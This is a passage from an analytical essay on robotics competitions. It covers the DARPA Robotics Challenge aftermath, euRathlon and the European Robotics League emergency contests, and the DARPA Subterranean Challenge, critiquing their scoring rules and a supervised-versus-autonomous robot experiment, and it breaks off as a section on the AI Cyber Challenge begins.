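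Part of that disappointment was fair by DARPA's own standard. Before the Finals, DARPA had said it expected robots about as competent as a two-year-old, able to carry out commands such as "Close the valve" by themselves. But an operator usually had to show the robot where the valve was. Atkeson and colleagues say that no robot could have been told to turn a particular valve, found it on a map of the building and chosen a suitable way to turn it. They also doubt that any of them could have coped with the real Fukushima plant.

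The falls are weaker evidence of failure. Robohub points out that there were few videos of falls from the Trials because tethers caught the robots, so more visible falls in 2015 don't mean that the robots had become worse at walking. In 2015 they worked without tethers, power cords or cabled connections, had a quarter of the time, and had to do the tasks one after another. Three teams still completed the whole course, including KAIST, which had scored just eight of 32 points at the Trials. That is a large improvement in 18 months, although the tasks and scoring had changed too much to calculate a rate.

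DARPA's officials called the Finals the beginning of a future in which robots work alongside people in disasters, which was optimistic given that the median team completed half the tasks. Atkeson and colleagues were more critical, observing that robotics laboratories had published many convincing videos, but most robots performed poorly once somebody else controlled the test. The event was more valuable as a measurement because it corrected the impression those videos had created. It was less successful at producing the independent, easily operated robots that DARPA had described.

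Both the critics and the participants wanted a second contest. Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvements from one, and noted that self-driving cars had reached real roads after three DARPA challenges. DARPA replied that it had never planned to continue beyond the Finals and that the work would continue at international events.

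## euRathlon and the European Robotics League emergency contests

Three months after DRC-Hubo won the DARPA Finals, KAIST showed the robot at euRathlon in Piombino, on the coast of Tuscany. euRathlon, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2015, was also inspired by the Fukushima accident, and required land, sea and air robots to respond to a single mock emergency. DARPA had tried to encourage autonomy by limiting the radio link, while euRathlon's judges gave points for autonomy and for cooperation between robots.

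### From one domain to three

The organisers started with one domain at a time. *The euRathlon 2015 grand challenge* (Ferri, Ferreira and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2013 land contest in Berchtesgaden, Germany, and the 2014 marine contest in La Spezia, Italy, as preparation for the final event.

In La Spezia, teams faced a different scenario on each of the first four days, such as inspecting a structure or surveying a dock, and a combination of them on the fifth. Four teams tried the combined scenario, but only the University of Girona, from Spain, and SAUC'ISSE, from the French engineering school ENSTA Bretagne, completed all three tasks.

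One scenario, in which robots had to close a stopcock and bring a ring to the surface, gave teams more time if their robots worked more autonomously. According to Robohub's *Winners of euRathlon 2014 sea competition recap* (2014), a team got 70 minutes if its robot worked autonomously, 55 if the operator sent only high-level commands and 40 if the operator used a joystick. The extra time made up for the slowness of autonomous robots but gave teams little reason to prefer them, since a team that could finish by joystick in 40 minutes did not need another 30. All three teams that took part completed the scenario. Most used full autonomy to inspect and touch the structure, and teleoperation for the ring and the stopcock.

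*Performance measures to improve evaluation of teams in the euRathlon 2014* (Petillot and Ferri, 2015) discusses how the judges evaluated that contest and how benchmarking could be applied to it. Petillot and Ferri argue that fair comparisons and rigorous metrics had become necessary because teams had been improving over almost twenty years of sea robotics contests. The main scoring changes for 2015 were that judges gave points for autonomy instead of extra time, and that the organisers adapted the benchmarking method from RoCKIn, the project with the test apartment and test factory, to measure single abilities as well as whole missions.

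The 2015 event lasted nine days and repeated the build-up from simple to combined scenarios. Teams practised for three days, then spent two days on trials for single robots, two on scenarios combining two domains, and two on the full mission, called the Grand Challenge. In one trial a land robot had to close a valve, and in another an underwater robot had to find a leak and close a valve. The land-and-sea scenario combined these tasks. Robohub's *Day Three at euRathlon 2015* (2015) explains that the land robot had to report which pipe was leaking so that the underwater robot could follow the same pipe and close its valve. The underwater robot had to do the same for the land robot, and the two had to synchronise closing the valves.

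The trials gave teams practice and let those with only one kind of robot compete. They also gave some evidence about whether a team that later failed had a weak robot or trouble working with its partners.

### The mission at Piombino

A disused tower on the shore, the Torre del Sale, stood in for the reactor building. Each entry had 100 minutes for three jobs:

- Find two missing workers, represented by mannequins in orange suits. They could be inside the building, outside it, floating in the sea or trapped under water.
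- Map the building and its surroundings, record damage and blocked entrances, and find a safe way to the machine room.
- Inspect four pipes on land and four matching pipes under water, find the leak, and close the correct valves in the machine room and under water at the same time.

Teams could choose the order of the tasks and, within limits, which robots to use. The organisers moved the workers, leaks, blocked routes and other objects between runs and never let teams into the building, so it was hard to overfit to the course. But moving the objects also meant that the six entries faced somewhat different tests. Three ran on one day and three on the next, so some of the difference in their scores may come from the layout or the weather.

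### How the judges scored it

Winfield, Franco and colleagues (2016), in *euRathlon 2015*, list five components of the score:

- Task achievements, such as reaching the unobstructed entrance or entering the machine room.
- Optional achievements, which earned bonus points. These included finding both workers within 30 minutes, sending live video, and direct cooperation between robots from different domains.
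- Autonomy class: 1 point for full autonomy, 0.5 for semi-autonomous operation and 0 for teleoperation.
- Penalties for manual intervention, which judges recorded separately for each achievement.
- Key penalties for critical errors, such as closing the wrong valve.

The value of autonomy depended on how often a team could earn the autonomy point. Consider a task with four achievements worth one point each: reach the entrance, go in, enter the machine room and close the valve. A teleoperated robot that does all four gets 4 points. An autonomous robot does the first three but cannot close the valve. If every achievement carries its own autonomy point, the autonomous robot wins with 3 + 3 = 6, and it would have tied with 2 + 2 = 4 even if it had stopped just inside the building. If the whole task carries only one autonomy point, it gets 3 + 1 = 4 and ties. A penalty of, say, one point for a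 manual intervention would then put it behind.

The first version might suit a research programme, which wants teams to attempt the harder method, but a plant manager would prefer the robot that closed the valve.

Judges decided how autonomous a robot was by watching the team. They scored maps and lists of objects from files that teams had to hand in within two hours after the mission. In that time a person could do much of the perception work by hand, just as Carnegie Mellon's editors had worked by hand in the two hours before DARPA's desert race. The later contests in La Spezia, in 2018 and 2019, banned manual perception to prevent this. *European Robotics League* (Studley, Carter and colleagues) explains that either the robot had to recognise an object during the run or a computer had to find it in the recordings afterwards.

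### Whole missions and single abilities

RoCKIn's method, which Amigoni and colleagues described in 2015, distinguishes task benchmarks, which score a complete robot system on a whole job, from functionality benchmarks, which score one ability, such as recognising objects. The organisers of euRathlon pictured the two kinds of benchmark as a grid with a column for each task and a row for each ability. Navigation, for example, is one row that crosses the columns for land and sea tasks.

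Winfield and colleagues argue that both task and functionality benchmarks are necessary. Functionality benchmarks help diagnose a poor mission score, but parts that work well separately may still fail when a team combines them. They ranked teams only on the task benchmarks and used the functionality benchmarks to show each team's strengths and weaknesses.

In 2015, on a scale from 0 to 1, the winning entry scored 1.0 for finding objects and 0.95 for its indoor and underwater maps, but only 0.56 for its outdoor map. ICARUS, a team with its own land, sea and air robots, had a perfect outdoor map but no indoor map, while a partnership of the teams Bebot and TomKyle had a perfect indoor map but no underwater map. These separate scores showed differences that the total score hid, since ICARUS and the Bebot partnership shared second place.

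The organisers had also planned to measure obstacle avoidance and object manipulation but did not get enough data. They took the mapping scores from the mission itself, so a missing indoor map could mean either that the mapping software failed or that no robot with a suitable sensor got far enough into the building. Studley and colleagues describe functionality benchmarks as experiments focused on one ability. A score taken from a 100-minute mission only partly fits that description, because other events in the mission can affect it.

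The European Robotics League brought the contest back to Piombino in September 2017. The European Robotics League's *ERL Emergency Scoring and Standings 2017/2018* shows how much a functionality score depends on its formula. For object recognition, the League combined precision *P*, the share of a team's reported objects that were correct, with recall *R*, the share of the real objects that it found:

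score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best pair, Telerob on land and ISEP/INESC TEC in the air, found nine of eleven objects and reported no false ones, for a score of 0.90. The scoring formula is hard to exploit because a team that reported everything it saw would have high recall but low precision.

The mapping formula was weaker because it averaged a map's accuracy with its ground coverage. ENSTA Bretagne scored 0.50 and came second with perfect accuracy and zero coverage. RoboCup Rescue's 2026 formula multiplies coverage by accuracy instead, so a map with zero coverage scores zero.

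The results also support measuring missions and abilities separately. Telerob and ISEP/INESC TEC were the best at recognising objects but came third in the land-and-air mission, behind two teams that had found fewer objects.

### A ranking that put achievements first

The 2015 score could trade autonomy against success. The League's general ranking rule, set out in the European Robotics League's *ERL Emergency Robots* (2017), did not allow this:

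1. If a robot does something forbidden, such as leaving the permitted flight area, it is disqualified.
2. The entry with more achievements ranks higher.
3. If two entries have the same number of achievements, the one with fewer penalties ranks higher. If they are still level, the faster one does.

In the example above, the teleoperated robot with four achievements now beats the autonomous robot with three, no matter how often its team had to intervene. Autonomy can affect the ranking only if the rules include it in the list of achievements or the restrictions on robots. For instance, the 2017 rules allowed teleoperation of marine robots only for manipulation.

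Penalties became much less important, and decided only one placing across the four missions of 2017. In the sea-and-air mission, Tuscany Robotics and a partnership of TomKyle and HSR Search and Rescue each had 16 achievements, and Tuscany Robotics came second because it had no penalties while the partnership had one. In the land-and-sea mission, Bebot and TomKyle came third with 11 achievements and three penalties, ahead of an entry with ten achievements and no penalties.

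This makes sense if the aim is to find out what robots can achieve at all, but it is less useful for finding out whether they can do it without help. Restarts, however, were heavily penalized. A team could remove and repair its robots as often as it liked, but it lost all the points it had earned in that domain and the clock kept running.

The Grand Challenge results for 2017 were:

| Land | Sea | Air | Achievements (of 98) | Penalties |
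|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telerob | University of Girona | ISEP/INESC TEC | 67 | 0 |
| IMM | Robdos | IIS Piombino CVP | 46 | 0 |
| Raptors | Oubot | Raptors | 40 | 0 |
| Tuscany Robotics | Tuscany Robotics | Tuscany Robotics | 38 | 3 |
| Bebot | TomKyle | HSR Search and Rescue | 33 | 2 |

Girona and ISEP/INESC TEC had also won in 2015, when Cobham supplied the land robot and the team scored 53 of 75 points. The winners earned about 70% of the available points both times, but the lists of achievements had changed, so the similar percentages don't mean that the robots had stopped improving.

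Winfield and colleagues consider the 2015 scoring a success because it clearly differentiated the teams and nobody appealed. The lack of appeals suggests that teams found the judging fair. But the differentiation was not especially clear, since there was a tie for second place among only six entries. Even clear differentiation would not show that the scoring measured the right thing.

The 2017 ranking also rested on each entry's best run. The League normally takes the median of a team's best five runs, but it held only one emergency tournament that season. Even the normal rule is generous. The 2020 rules let organisers offer up to seven attempts, and the median of the best five is the third-best result. With seven attempts, a robot that completes a task half the time would have a 77% chance of getting credit for it.

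### Radio, interfaces and practice

All the 2015 teams had trouble with radio. Most expected to control their land robots over Wi-Fi, but the signal did not reach far enough. Some had robots drop repeaters along the way, and others used several land robots as a chain of relays. Teams could therefore respond to a poor link by trying to improve it, not only by making their robots more autonomous.

The aerial teams had similar problems two years later. In Robohub's *Energy, enthusiasm and spirit of cooperation* (2017), Francisco Javier Pérez Grau of the Centre for Advanced Aerospace Technologies, one of the organisers, took these problems as confirmation that aerial robots need more autonomy on board. Andreas Ciossek of Telerob, part of the winning entry, agreed that autonomy had proved useful, but wanted the contest to focus more on how robots and people work together. Marc Carreras of Girona,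 also part of the winning entry, said that the team's underwater robot had made maps and detected some targets autonomously, which is a more modest claim than full autonomy.

The 2015 organisers also criticised many of the interfaces, which put severe strain on operators working in hot tents. Teams lost points when somebody had to intervene, but the scoring did not distinguish a bad interface from a bad robot.

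Studley and colleagues conclude from the later contests in La Spezia that teams need enough time to practise on site, especially marine teams, which may have no access to the sea at home. They also report that teams improved over the years, particularly those that kept coming back, and credit this to the policy of making the tasks harder each time. Returning teams did gain experience, but teams that were already doing well may also have been more likely to return.

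### Did the robots cooperate, or did their operators?

Few teams could enter the Grand Challenge alone. Of the 16 teams at Piombino in 2015, only three had robots for all three domains. The organisers therefore helped the others to find partners, and ten teams ended up in six entries, half of them partnerships. In 2017, four of the five entries were partnerships. (Two teams from ENSTA covered all three domains across the smaller missions but have no score for the Grand Challenge.)

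Pairing teams let more of them take part, but it changed what the contest measured. Winfield and colleagues find the victory of Cobham, Girona and ISEP/INESC TEC particularly impressive because the teams had never worked together before they arrived in Piombino in 2015. Close cooperation between the robots is unlikely to have decided the result, because the partners had only about a week to make separately designed machines exchange information.

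A simpler explanation is that the partners had very good robots. Cobham had won the land trial for closing valves, and Girona had won the sea trial for finding a leak and closing a valve. A partnership could combine specialists, which a single university team could not do.

The rules did not require the robots to communicate directly with each other. The 2017 rulebook counts it as cooperation when one robot's operator passes information to another operator, who then commands a second robot. For example, an underwater robot could film the leaking pipe, its operator could read the number aloud, and the land robot's operator could drive it to the matching valve. The 2015 scoring gave a bonus for direct communication, but teams could still earn the valve points without it.

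Teams also lost no points for using extra people. In 2017 a team could have up to eight people in its control stations, including an operator for each robot and someone to coordinate them. In RoboCup Rescue's 2003 contest, by contrast, a second operator cut a team's score by more than half.

Winfield and colleagues observed that the most successful teams had set up and rehearsed clear ways for people to pass information between the control stations. They concluded that "the real challenges are often not technical but human". This seems right as a description of what decided the contest, and it means that the ranking partly measured how well groups of people coordinated.

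Two committees of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave separate prizes in 2015 for autonomy and for coordination between robots. Robohub's *euRathlon 2015 announces Grand Challenge winners* (2015) reports that ICARUS won both, although it only tied for second place overall. Two prizes from one event are weak evidence, but they fit the view that the total score mostly measured whether teams completed the tasks, regardless of how robots and people divided the work.

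After a real accident, several organisations would probably send robots, with crews who had never met, and somebody would have to coordinate them. A contest that makes unfamiliar crews work together is a reasonable rehearsal for this, but it doesn't test whether robots can cooperate by themselves.

The League later tried to test the robots more directly. From 2018 it held smaller contests, each covering two domains, in which underwater robots had to navigate and recognise objects autonomously. In one task the robot had to identify the colour of a buoy and choose its next action accordingly, such as circling the buoy clockwise. Most teams still needed partners, because only one of the five teams in La Spezia in 2018, and one of seven in 2019, had both a land and an underwater robot.

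The *ERL Emergency Service Robots Rulebook* (Ferreira, Ferri and colleagues, 2020) included autonomy and cooperation in its list of achievements. A land robot had to reach one waypoint autonomously to get the point for it, and the missing worker and the open entrance had to be detected automatically. Closing one valve earned a point if the robot did it autonomously, and closing another earned a point if the operator did it. Read literally, these rules would give a robot that closed both valves by itself only one of the two points. Underwater robots were allowed no manual help, and land robots were allowed at most two interventions per run.

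In the land-and-sea mission, four of the more than 50 achievements rewarded cooperation between robots. The underwater robot had to send the land robot a message identifying the damaged pipe, and the land robot had to send the underwater robot a message saying where to look for damage to the dock wall. Each message earned one point for being sent and one for being received. The messages could pass through the control station, but people could not help relay them, and teams had to submit logs so that the referees could check.

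This measures communication between robots much better than the 2015 bonus did, because it specifies the message and leaves a record. However, the mission still did not depend heavily on communication. There were four pipes and four matching sets of valves, and the draft rules disqualified a team only for closing more than one wrong valve. A land robot that had received no message from its partner could therefore pick one at random, with a one in four chance of being right and no listed penalty for a mistake.

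## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, 2018 to 2021

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge discouraged large control crews and guessing, both of which the European emergency contests had allowed. Only one person could command a team's robots during a run, and each team could submit only a limited number of reports, including wrong ones.

The robots searched tunnels, underground city structures and caves for objects called artifacts, such as backpacks, ropes and warm mannequins that stood in for survivors. DARPA had in mind rescues in caves, in collapsed mines and after earthquakes, as well as military missions in which robots scout ahead of soldiers. It ran two contests side by side, a Systems contest in which teams built real robots and a Virtual contest in which they wrote software for simulated ones.

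The Systems teams competed at the Tunnel Circuit in August 2019 and the Urban Circuit in February 2020. The pandemic forced DARPA to cancel the physical Cave Circuit later that year, so only the simulated version went ahead. The Final, in September 2021, combined all three settings in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. According to DARPA, eight teams brought real robots and ten competed in simulation.

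### Points, positions and time

Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), a team had to report what kind of artifact it had found and where, as three coordinates measured from the starting gate. The report earned one point if the type was right and the position was within 5 metres of the true one, and nothing otherwise.

All ten types of artifact counted the same, so finding a survivor earned no more points than finding a vent, and a team could win without finding any survivors. This is odd for a rescue contest. The scoring makes more sense as a measure of how much of the course the robots had searched, and DARPA placed the artifacts to reward teams that explored more of it.

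The 5-metre limit also made the score a test of mapping. GPS does not work underground, so the robots had to work out their positions from their own sensors, and a small error at the start grew with distance. A robot that misjudged its direction at the gate by 0.6 degrees would be about 5 metres off after 500 metres. To help, DARPA put markers with known coordinates on the gate and two more 15 to 30 metres inside the course. Teams had to send DARPA an updated 3D map at least every ten seconds. The map earned no points itself, but it affected the score because a team with a badly distorted map would report its artifacts in the wrong places.

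Speed earned no points directly either. Early replies in DARPA's *Questions and Answers* (2021) show that the agency first planned to make an artifact's value depend on when a team reported it. DARPA dropped that idea and instead made the course so large that a team had to move fast to find most of the artifacts.

If two teams had the same score, the one whose last valid report reached DARPA first ranked higher. The time at which a robot saw an object did not count, so a team could lose a tiebreak while its robot was returning to radio range to report a discovery.

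The Final came down to this rule. Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* gives the result of the deciding run, the Prize Round:

| Team | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |

CSIRO Data61, a partnership of Australia's national science agency, the company Emesent and Georgia Tech, sent its last valid report slightly later than CERBERUS and came second. Each team had only one 60-minute run in the Prize Round, so the result is weak evidence of which of the two was better. DARPA had also held two 30-minute preliminary runs, but every team advanced and the points did not carry over.

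The order had been very different two years earlier. Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that Explorer won the Tunnel Circuit with 25 of 40 points and that CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, came second with 11. Neither team finished in the top three at the Final. Their rivals had two years to improve, and the Final tested more than tunnels.

### The price of a wrong report

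DARPA limited the number of reports to discourage guessing. In 2018 it suggested a cap of twice the number of artifacts, and it used that cap in the circuits. For the Final it left a margin of only five:

| Event | Artifacts per run | Reports allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel and Urban Circuits | 20 | 40 |
| Final, preliminary runs | 20 | 25 |
| Final, Prize Round | 40 | 45 |
| Final, Virtual contest | 20 | 25 |

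Blind guessing would have earned almost nothing under any of these caps. Suppose a course has 1 kilometre of passages and 40 artifacts, spread evenly and divided equally among ten types. A report covers 10 metres of passage, 5 in each direction, so a random position has on average 0.4 artifacts in range. A random type is right one time in ten, so each guess earns an average of 0.04 points. A team that guessed with all 45 reports would score about two points.

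The cap on reports mattered for informed guesses, where a robot had seen something but nobody was sure what it was. Even then, the cap was looser than the margin of five suggests, because only a team that found all 40 artifacts would have been limited to five wrong reports. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, with 23 correct reports each, could have made 22. Because a wrong report did not lose a point and an unused report was worth nothing at the end, a team had good reason to be careful early in the run and submit its doubtful candidates in the last few minutes.

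DARPA's server also told teams within about a second whether a report had scored. If a picture showed either a rope or a helmet, a team could find out which by submitting a report for each. DARPA accepted some guessing of this kind. In 2019, when teams could expect two reports per artifact, a competitor worried that teams would hold back reports until they were sure of the position. DARPA answered that they had enough attempts to send an early report and a more accurate one later. DARPA also warned that it might reject reports from parts of the course that a team's robots had not explored.

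The cap was more of a constraint because the artifact-detection software raised so many false alarms. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), most of them from CSIRO, explain why in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. CSIRO Data61's detectors worked less well in places they had not been trained on, so the team made them very sensitive to avoid missing real artifacts. The team could not send all of these detections to DARPA, and its operator checked each one before deciding whether to submit it.

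### Keeping the course unknown

DARPA wanted to test robots in places they had never seen, but it also planned several runs at each site. In 2018, a competitor pointed out that in LAGR, an earlier DARPA programme for ground robots, one team had used its first run to map the course and its later runs to score points with that map. The competitor added that even if the robots started each run with an empty memory, the operator would remember the course.

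DARPA did not forbid teams to use what they had learned. It tried to make the knowledge useless or keep teams from getting it:

- After DARPA announced the site, teams could enter it only for their scored runs.
- Between runs, DARPA planned to add sections and obstacles, block passages and move artifacts.
- In the Prize Round, it kept supervisors and pit crews away from the rest of their teams, without phones or other wireless devices, so that nobody could pass on information from an earlier run.
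- Officials watched the people at the base station, the computers through which a team communicated with its robots.

This was sensible, because a ban would have been almost impossible to enforce. Officials can't tell whether an operator sends a robot left because of the map on the screen or because a survivor was there last time. DARPA had taken a similar approach in the Urban Challenge, releasing the mission file only five minutes before the start.

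However, changing the course makes scores harder to compare, as at euRathlon. DARPA probably kept the course much the same for every team in the Prize Round, since it would otherwise have had little reason to isolate the teams so strictly.

DARPA announced the artifact types in advance and, where possible, planned to give model numbers so that teams could buy the same items. A team could train its software on the exact drill and backpack it would have to find. The contest tested whether robots could search an unknown place for known objects, which is easier than searching for any backpack a missing person might have carried. Teams did not know how many artifacts of each type there were, so they could not work out by elimination which ones remained.

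### One supervisor and a crew that could not look

DARPA allowed each team five people at the course entrance. Only one, the human supervisor, could see the maps and camera images, send commands to the robots on the course or approve reports. The other four were a pit crew who launched the robots, changed batteries and made repairs.

To stop the crew from acting as extra operators, the rules let them see status data, such as a robot's battery level, but not course data, meaning anything about the map or the artifacts. The crew could talk freely with the supervisor, so they could warn that a battery was low, but they could not help search the images for a backpack. If a robot came back through the gate, they could plug in a cable or remove its storage drive to get the data to the supervisor. Even a robot with a broken radio could therefore earn points if it found its way out.

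Nobody from the team could enter the course. If a robot fell over 
when it was 200 metres inside, it had to get up by itself or stay there until the run ended. At the Robotics Challenge, a team could reset its robot by taking a ten-minute penalty. The stricter rule suits the scenario better, because rescuers have less need for a robot where they can safely walk in to pick it up.

Losing a robot didn't end the run, however. Teams could send in as many robots as they liked, and DARPA told them to plan for losses. This rewarded spare robots as well as reliable ones. It also gave richer teams an advantage, because DARPA set no limit on what the robots cost. Some teams had DARPA funding and others funded themselves. For the last stage, DARPA planned to give up to six Systems teams $1.5 million each, based on their circuit results. Some of the differences in score may therefore reflect budgets.

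DARPA allowed teleoperation but said it did not expect it to be a viable strategy. Each team had several robots and one supervisor, who could not drive one robot by joystick without leaving the others alone. Radio signals also fade quickly behind rock and around corners, so a robot that went deep enough lost contact. DARPA had interfered with the connection at the Robotics Challenge, but it had no plans to do so here because the course itself would disrupt communication.

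### Robots that come back to report

An artifact that a robot had found but not reported earned no points, so teams had to decide how far a robot should go beyond radio range. A robot moving at half a metre per second that is 300 metres past the last point with a signal, for example, would need ten minutes to return to radio range, a sixth of the run. If it had dropped a radio relay halfway along that stretch, it would need only five.

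Teams used both methods. Under CoSTAR's plan, some robots explored at the edge of the map and others extended the wireless network. A robot could also continue without a connection and return later to deliver what it had found. CERBERUS used a rover with a large antenna, connected to the base station by optical fibre, and had its walking robots drop relays along the way.

CSIRO Data61 made the trip back a task like any other. Robinson and colleagues describe how its robots shared out the work:

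1. Each robot builds its own map and keeps a list of places to explore, such as the unexplored branch of a junction.
2. When robots meet or have a radio link, they exchange data. If one breaks down, another can take over the places it had left to explore.
3. The robots bid for tasks, and the one that is best placed and equipped gets the job.
4. From time to time, a robot drives towards the base until it has uploaded everything. It also delivers the data it has collected from other robots, which can then keep exploring.

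The supervisor could leave all this to the software or change the priorities, for example by marking an area on the map as important. The team called this directed autonomy, a form of supervised autonomy, and found it the most effective way to run the robots. But the software could not determine where to drop relays, so the supervisor had to order each drop.

Anyone searching a mine by robot would need most of these designs, whatever the rules. The scoring rule only made the need more pressing, since no team could earn a point for data that stayed underground. Teams are more explicit about the effect of the single-supervisor requirement. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) credits it with pushing teams to develop a high level of autonomy.

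CERBERUS also responded by making the supervisor's job easier. At the Tunnel and Urban Circuits, its supervisor had to use different computers for different robots and for the artifacts. Between those two events, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), the team improved the interface so that one person could control several robots, and changed how much data the robots sent back. It then built a better version for the Final. A limit on people therefore rewards good interfaces as well as independent robots.

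Teams brought mixed fleets because few machines can handle all the terrain the courses included. DARPA wanted versatile systems and warned teams to expect stairs, vertical shafts and passages only a metre high or wide. At the Final, CERBERUS relied mainly on four ANYmal C robots, which walk on four legs, and also brought drones. CSIRO Data61 combined tracked vehicles, drones and Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Sensors varied less, and virtually all teams built their maps mainly with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark.

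People did much of the work of recognising artifacts. CERBERUS's human supervisor could approve or discard each detection, and could report an artifact that only a person had noticed in the camera images. DARPA had told teams early on that this was allowed. A score of 23 therefore reflects the robots' ability to get a camera close enough to 23 artifacts, map them accurately and get the data out, as well as a person's ability to tell real artifacts from false detections.

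### The Virtual contest

In the Virtual contest, nobody could help once the run had begun. Teams sent in their software, and DARPA ran it on courses that they had not seen. The simulated robots had to explore, recognise artifacts and report them over a simulated radio that faded underground. The most important differences between the two contests at the Final were:

| | Systems | Virtual |
|---|---|---|
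| Human help during a run | One supervisor and up to four pit crew | None |
| Fleet | Any number of robots at any cost | Ready-made models worth up to 1,000 credits, with at most five of one type |
| Starting position | Worked out from markers at the gate | Given exactly by the simulator |
| Deciding score | One 60-minute run | Average over repeated 60-minute runs on several courses |

Each model had a price in credits, which DARPA based on factors such as cost, size and sensors. A team could buy a few robots with good sensors or more robots with worse ones. Because everyone had the same models and budget, differences in score came from the software and from how teams spent their credits. That makes the Virtual contest a better test of software than the Systems contest, where a team could also gain an advantage by building or buying better machines.

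It also measured reliability better. DARPA ran each entry *n* times on each of *m* courses and calculated

event score = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*ij*</sub>]

where *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of points in run *j* on course *i*. The repeats were there to account for random variation, and the different courses to test versatility. The Tunnel Circuit for real robots had used another rule, under which each team had two runs on each of two courses and only the better one counted. Suppose one team scores 10 and 20 on a course, and another scores 17 both times. The first wins under the Tunnel Circuit's rule, by 20 to 17, but the second wins on average, by 17 to 15. A rescuer who gets only one attempt would probably prefer the second team.

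The averages covered a fair range of places. At the Virtual Cave Circuit in November 2020, DARPA tested software from 16 teams on eight courses, according to DVIDS's *DARPA Subterranean Challenge Cave Circuit Recap*. Testing each team several times in eight physical caves would have taken months.

DARPA also tried to keep teams from exploiting the simulator, as IHMC had done in 2013 by making its robot hover above a car seat. The rules prohibited teams from bypassing the simulated battery, radio or crash damage. Simulated caves still leave out some difficulties of real ones, such as a track that jams or a robot that fails to start.

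Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event* names Dynamo as the Virtual winner. The difference between its score and CERBERUS's is a poor measure of how much the human supervisor contributed, because the two teams searched different courses with different robots, for 20 artifacts in one case and 40 in the other. Unlike Dynamo, CERBERUS also had to cope with real hardware and find its own starting position.

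The Virtual contest shows that software could do the whole job by itself in simulation, including deciding what to report under a tight cap. Measuring what a supervisor adds would require running the same robots over the same course with and without one.

### The same robots with and without a supervisor

Robinson and colleagues did this with CSIRO Data61's robots. They first analysed four earlier 60-minute runs in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland, which the CSIRO team had organised after DARPA cancelled the Cave Circuit. The operators had teleoperated the robots for only about 9 of the 240 minutes. The team had found 16 of 44 artifacts, four in each run. The robots detected 14 of these, and the operator spotted the other two on the map. With so little steering, it seemed possible that the robots would have done nearly as well alone.

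The researchers then ran a controlled experiment of 12 runs over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Each run lasted 30 minutes, with 16 artifacts to find and usually three robots, two tracked vehicles and a Spot. (In one pair of runs there were four.) The researchers changed the course every day with fences and barrels. On each day, two expert operators each did two runs:

- In the supervised run, the operator could steer the robots, set waypoints and change their priorities at any time.
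- In the autonomous run, the operator sent the robots off and could not intervene again. The operator still approved detections before they counted, but could not correct a wrong type or position.

This gave six pairs of runs, each with the same operator, course and artifact positions:

| Course | Pair | Supervised (of 16) | Autonomous (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
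| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **90 of 96 (94%)** | **79 of 96 (82%)** |

Robinson and colleagues give the autonomous total as 81, but their tables add up to 79 unless one counts two artifacts that the operator reported after time ran out. They say these two did not score.

The supervised team did better in three pairs and tied in the other three. Most of the difference comes from one pair, with 14 artifacts against 7. In that pair's autonomous run, one robot got through a narrow opening created by an added obstacle but did not continue into the area beyond. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have got it moving again. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. The supervisor seems to have helped a great deal when the robots got stuck but little otherwise.

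Operators achieved this with only about two minutes of teleoperation per supervised run. The robots spent 70% of the time on tasks they carried out themselves under the operator's direction. The supervised robots also covered more ground, about 17,700 square metres in total against 15,900. In each condition, safety staff had to stop a robot two or three times in six runs, which is too few stops to compare the conditions.

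Supervision had drawbacks too. Operators rated the supervised runs as significantly more demanding and handled detections more slowly. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the autonomous runs, and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Such delays could matter in the Final, where CSIRO Data61 lost first place because its last report came slightly later than the winner's.

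But the order of the runs may explain part of this delay. The supervised run always came first, so by the autonomous run the operator had already seen the same artifacts in the same places and could recognise them faster. The researchers could have avoided this by having each operator start with the autonomous run on some days. Moving the artifacts before the second run would also have helped, though the two courses would then have differed.

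After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less, even though both already had about 100 runs of experience. One recalled a cave run in which operators lost confidence in the software, took over, and damaged the robots by rolling them over. The operators' greater trust seems justified for courses like these, but acting on it would have lost half the points in the pair with the narrow gap.

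The autonomous runs also had some human help, unlike those in the Virtual contest. A person still filtered out false alarms, and staff had placed the radio relays beforehand because the software could not. The experiment therefore measures what steering adds, but not what the supervisor at the Final contributed by judging detections freely and deciding where to drop relays. A robot team with no human help would probably have scored lower than 82%.

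These percentages also don't carry over to harder places. The researchers' team found 94% of the artifacts at its own site under supervision, but only 58% at the Final and 36% in the Chillagoe caves. Robots probably get stuck more often in harder places, which would make a supervisor more valuable. But they also lose radio contact more often, and then the supervisor can't help them. The experiment had only two operators, both experts, so it can't show how a newly trained firefighter would do. The researchers were also testing their own team's robots at their own site.

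## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

Like the Subterranean Challenge's Virtual contest, the AI Cyber Challenge had no human supervisors. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which search a program's source code for security flaws and repair them. Each system combined large language models with a scaffold, meaning the software, prompts and tools that let a model act as an agent. When the scored round of the final opened in June 2025, DARPA cut off the teams' access to their systems, which then ran without human help for about 143 hours.

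DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, because hospitals and utilities depend on open-source software. The seven best teams in the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024).

### Real programs with planted flaws

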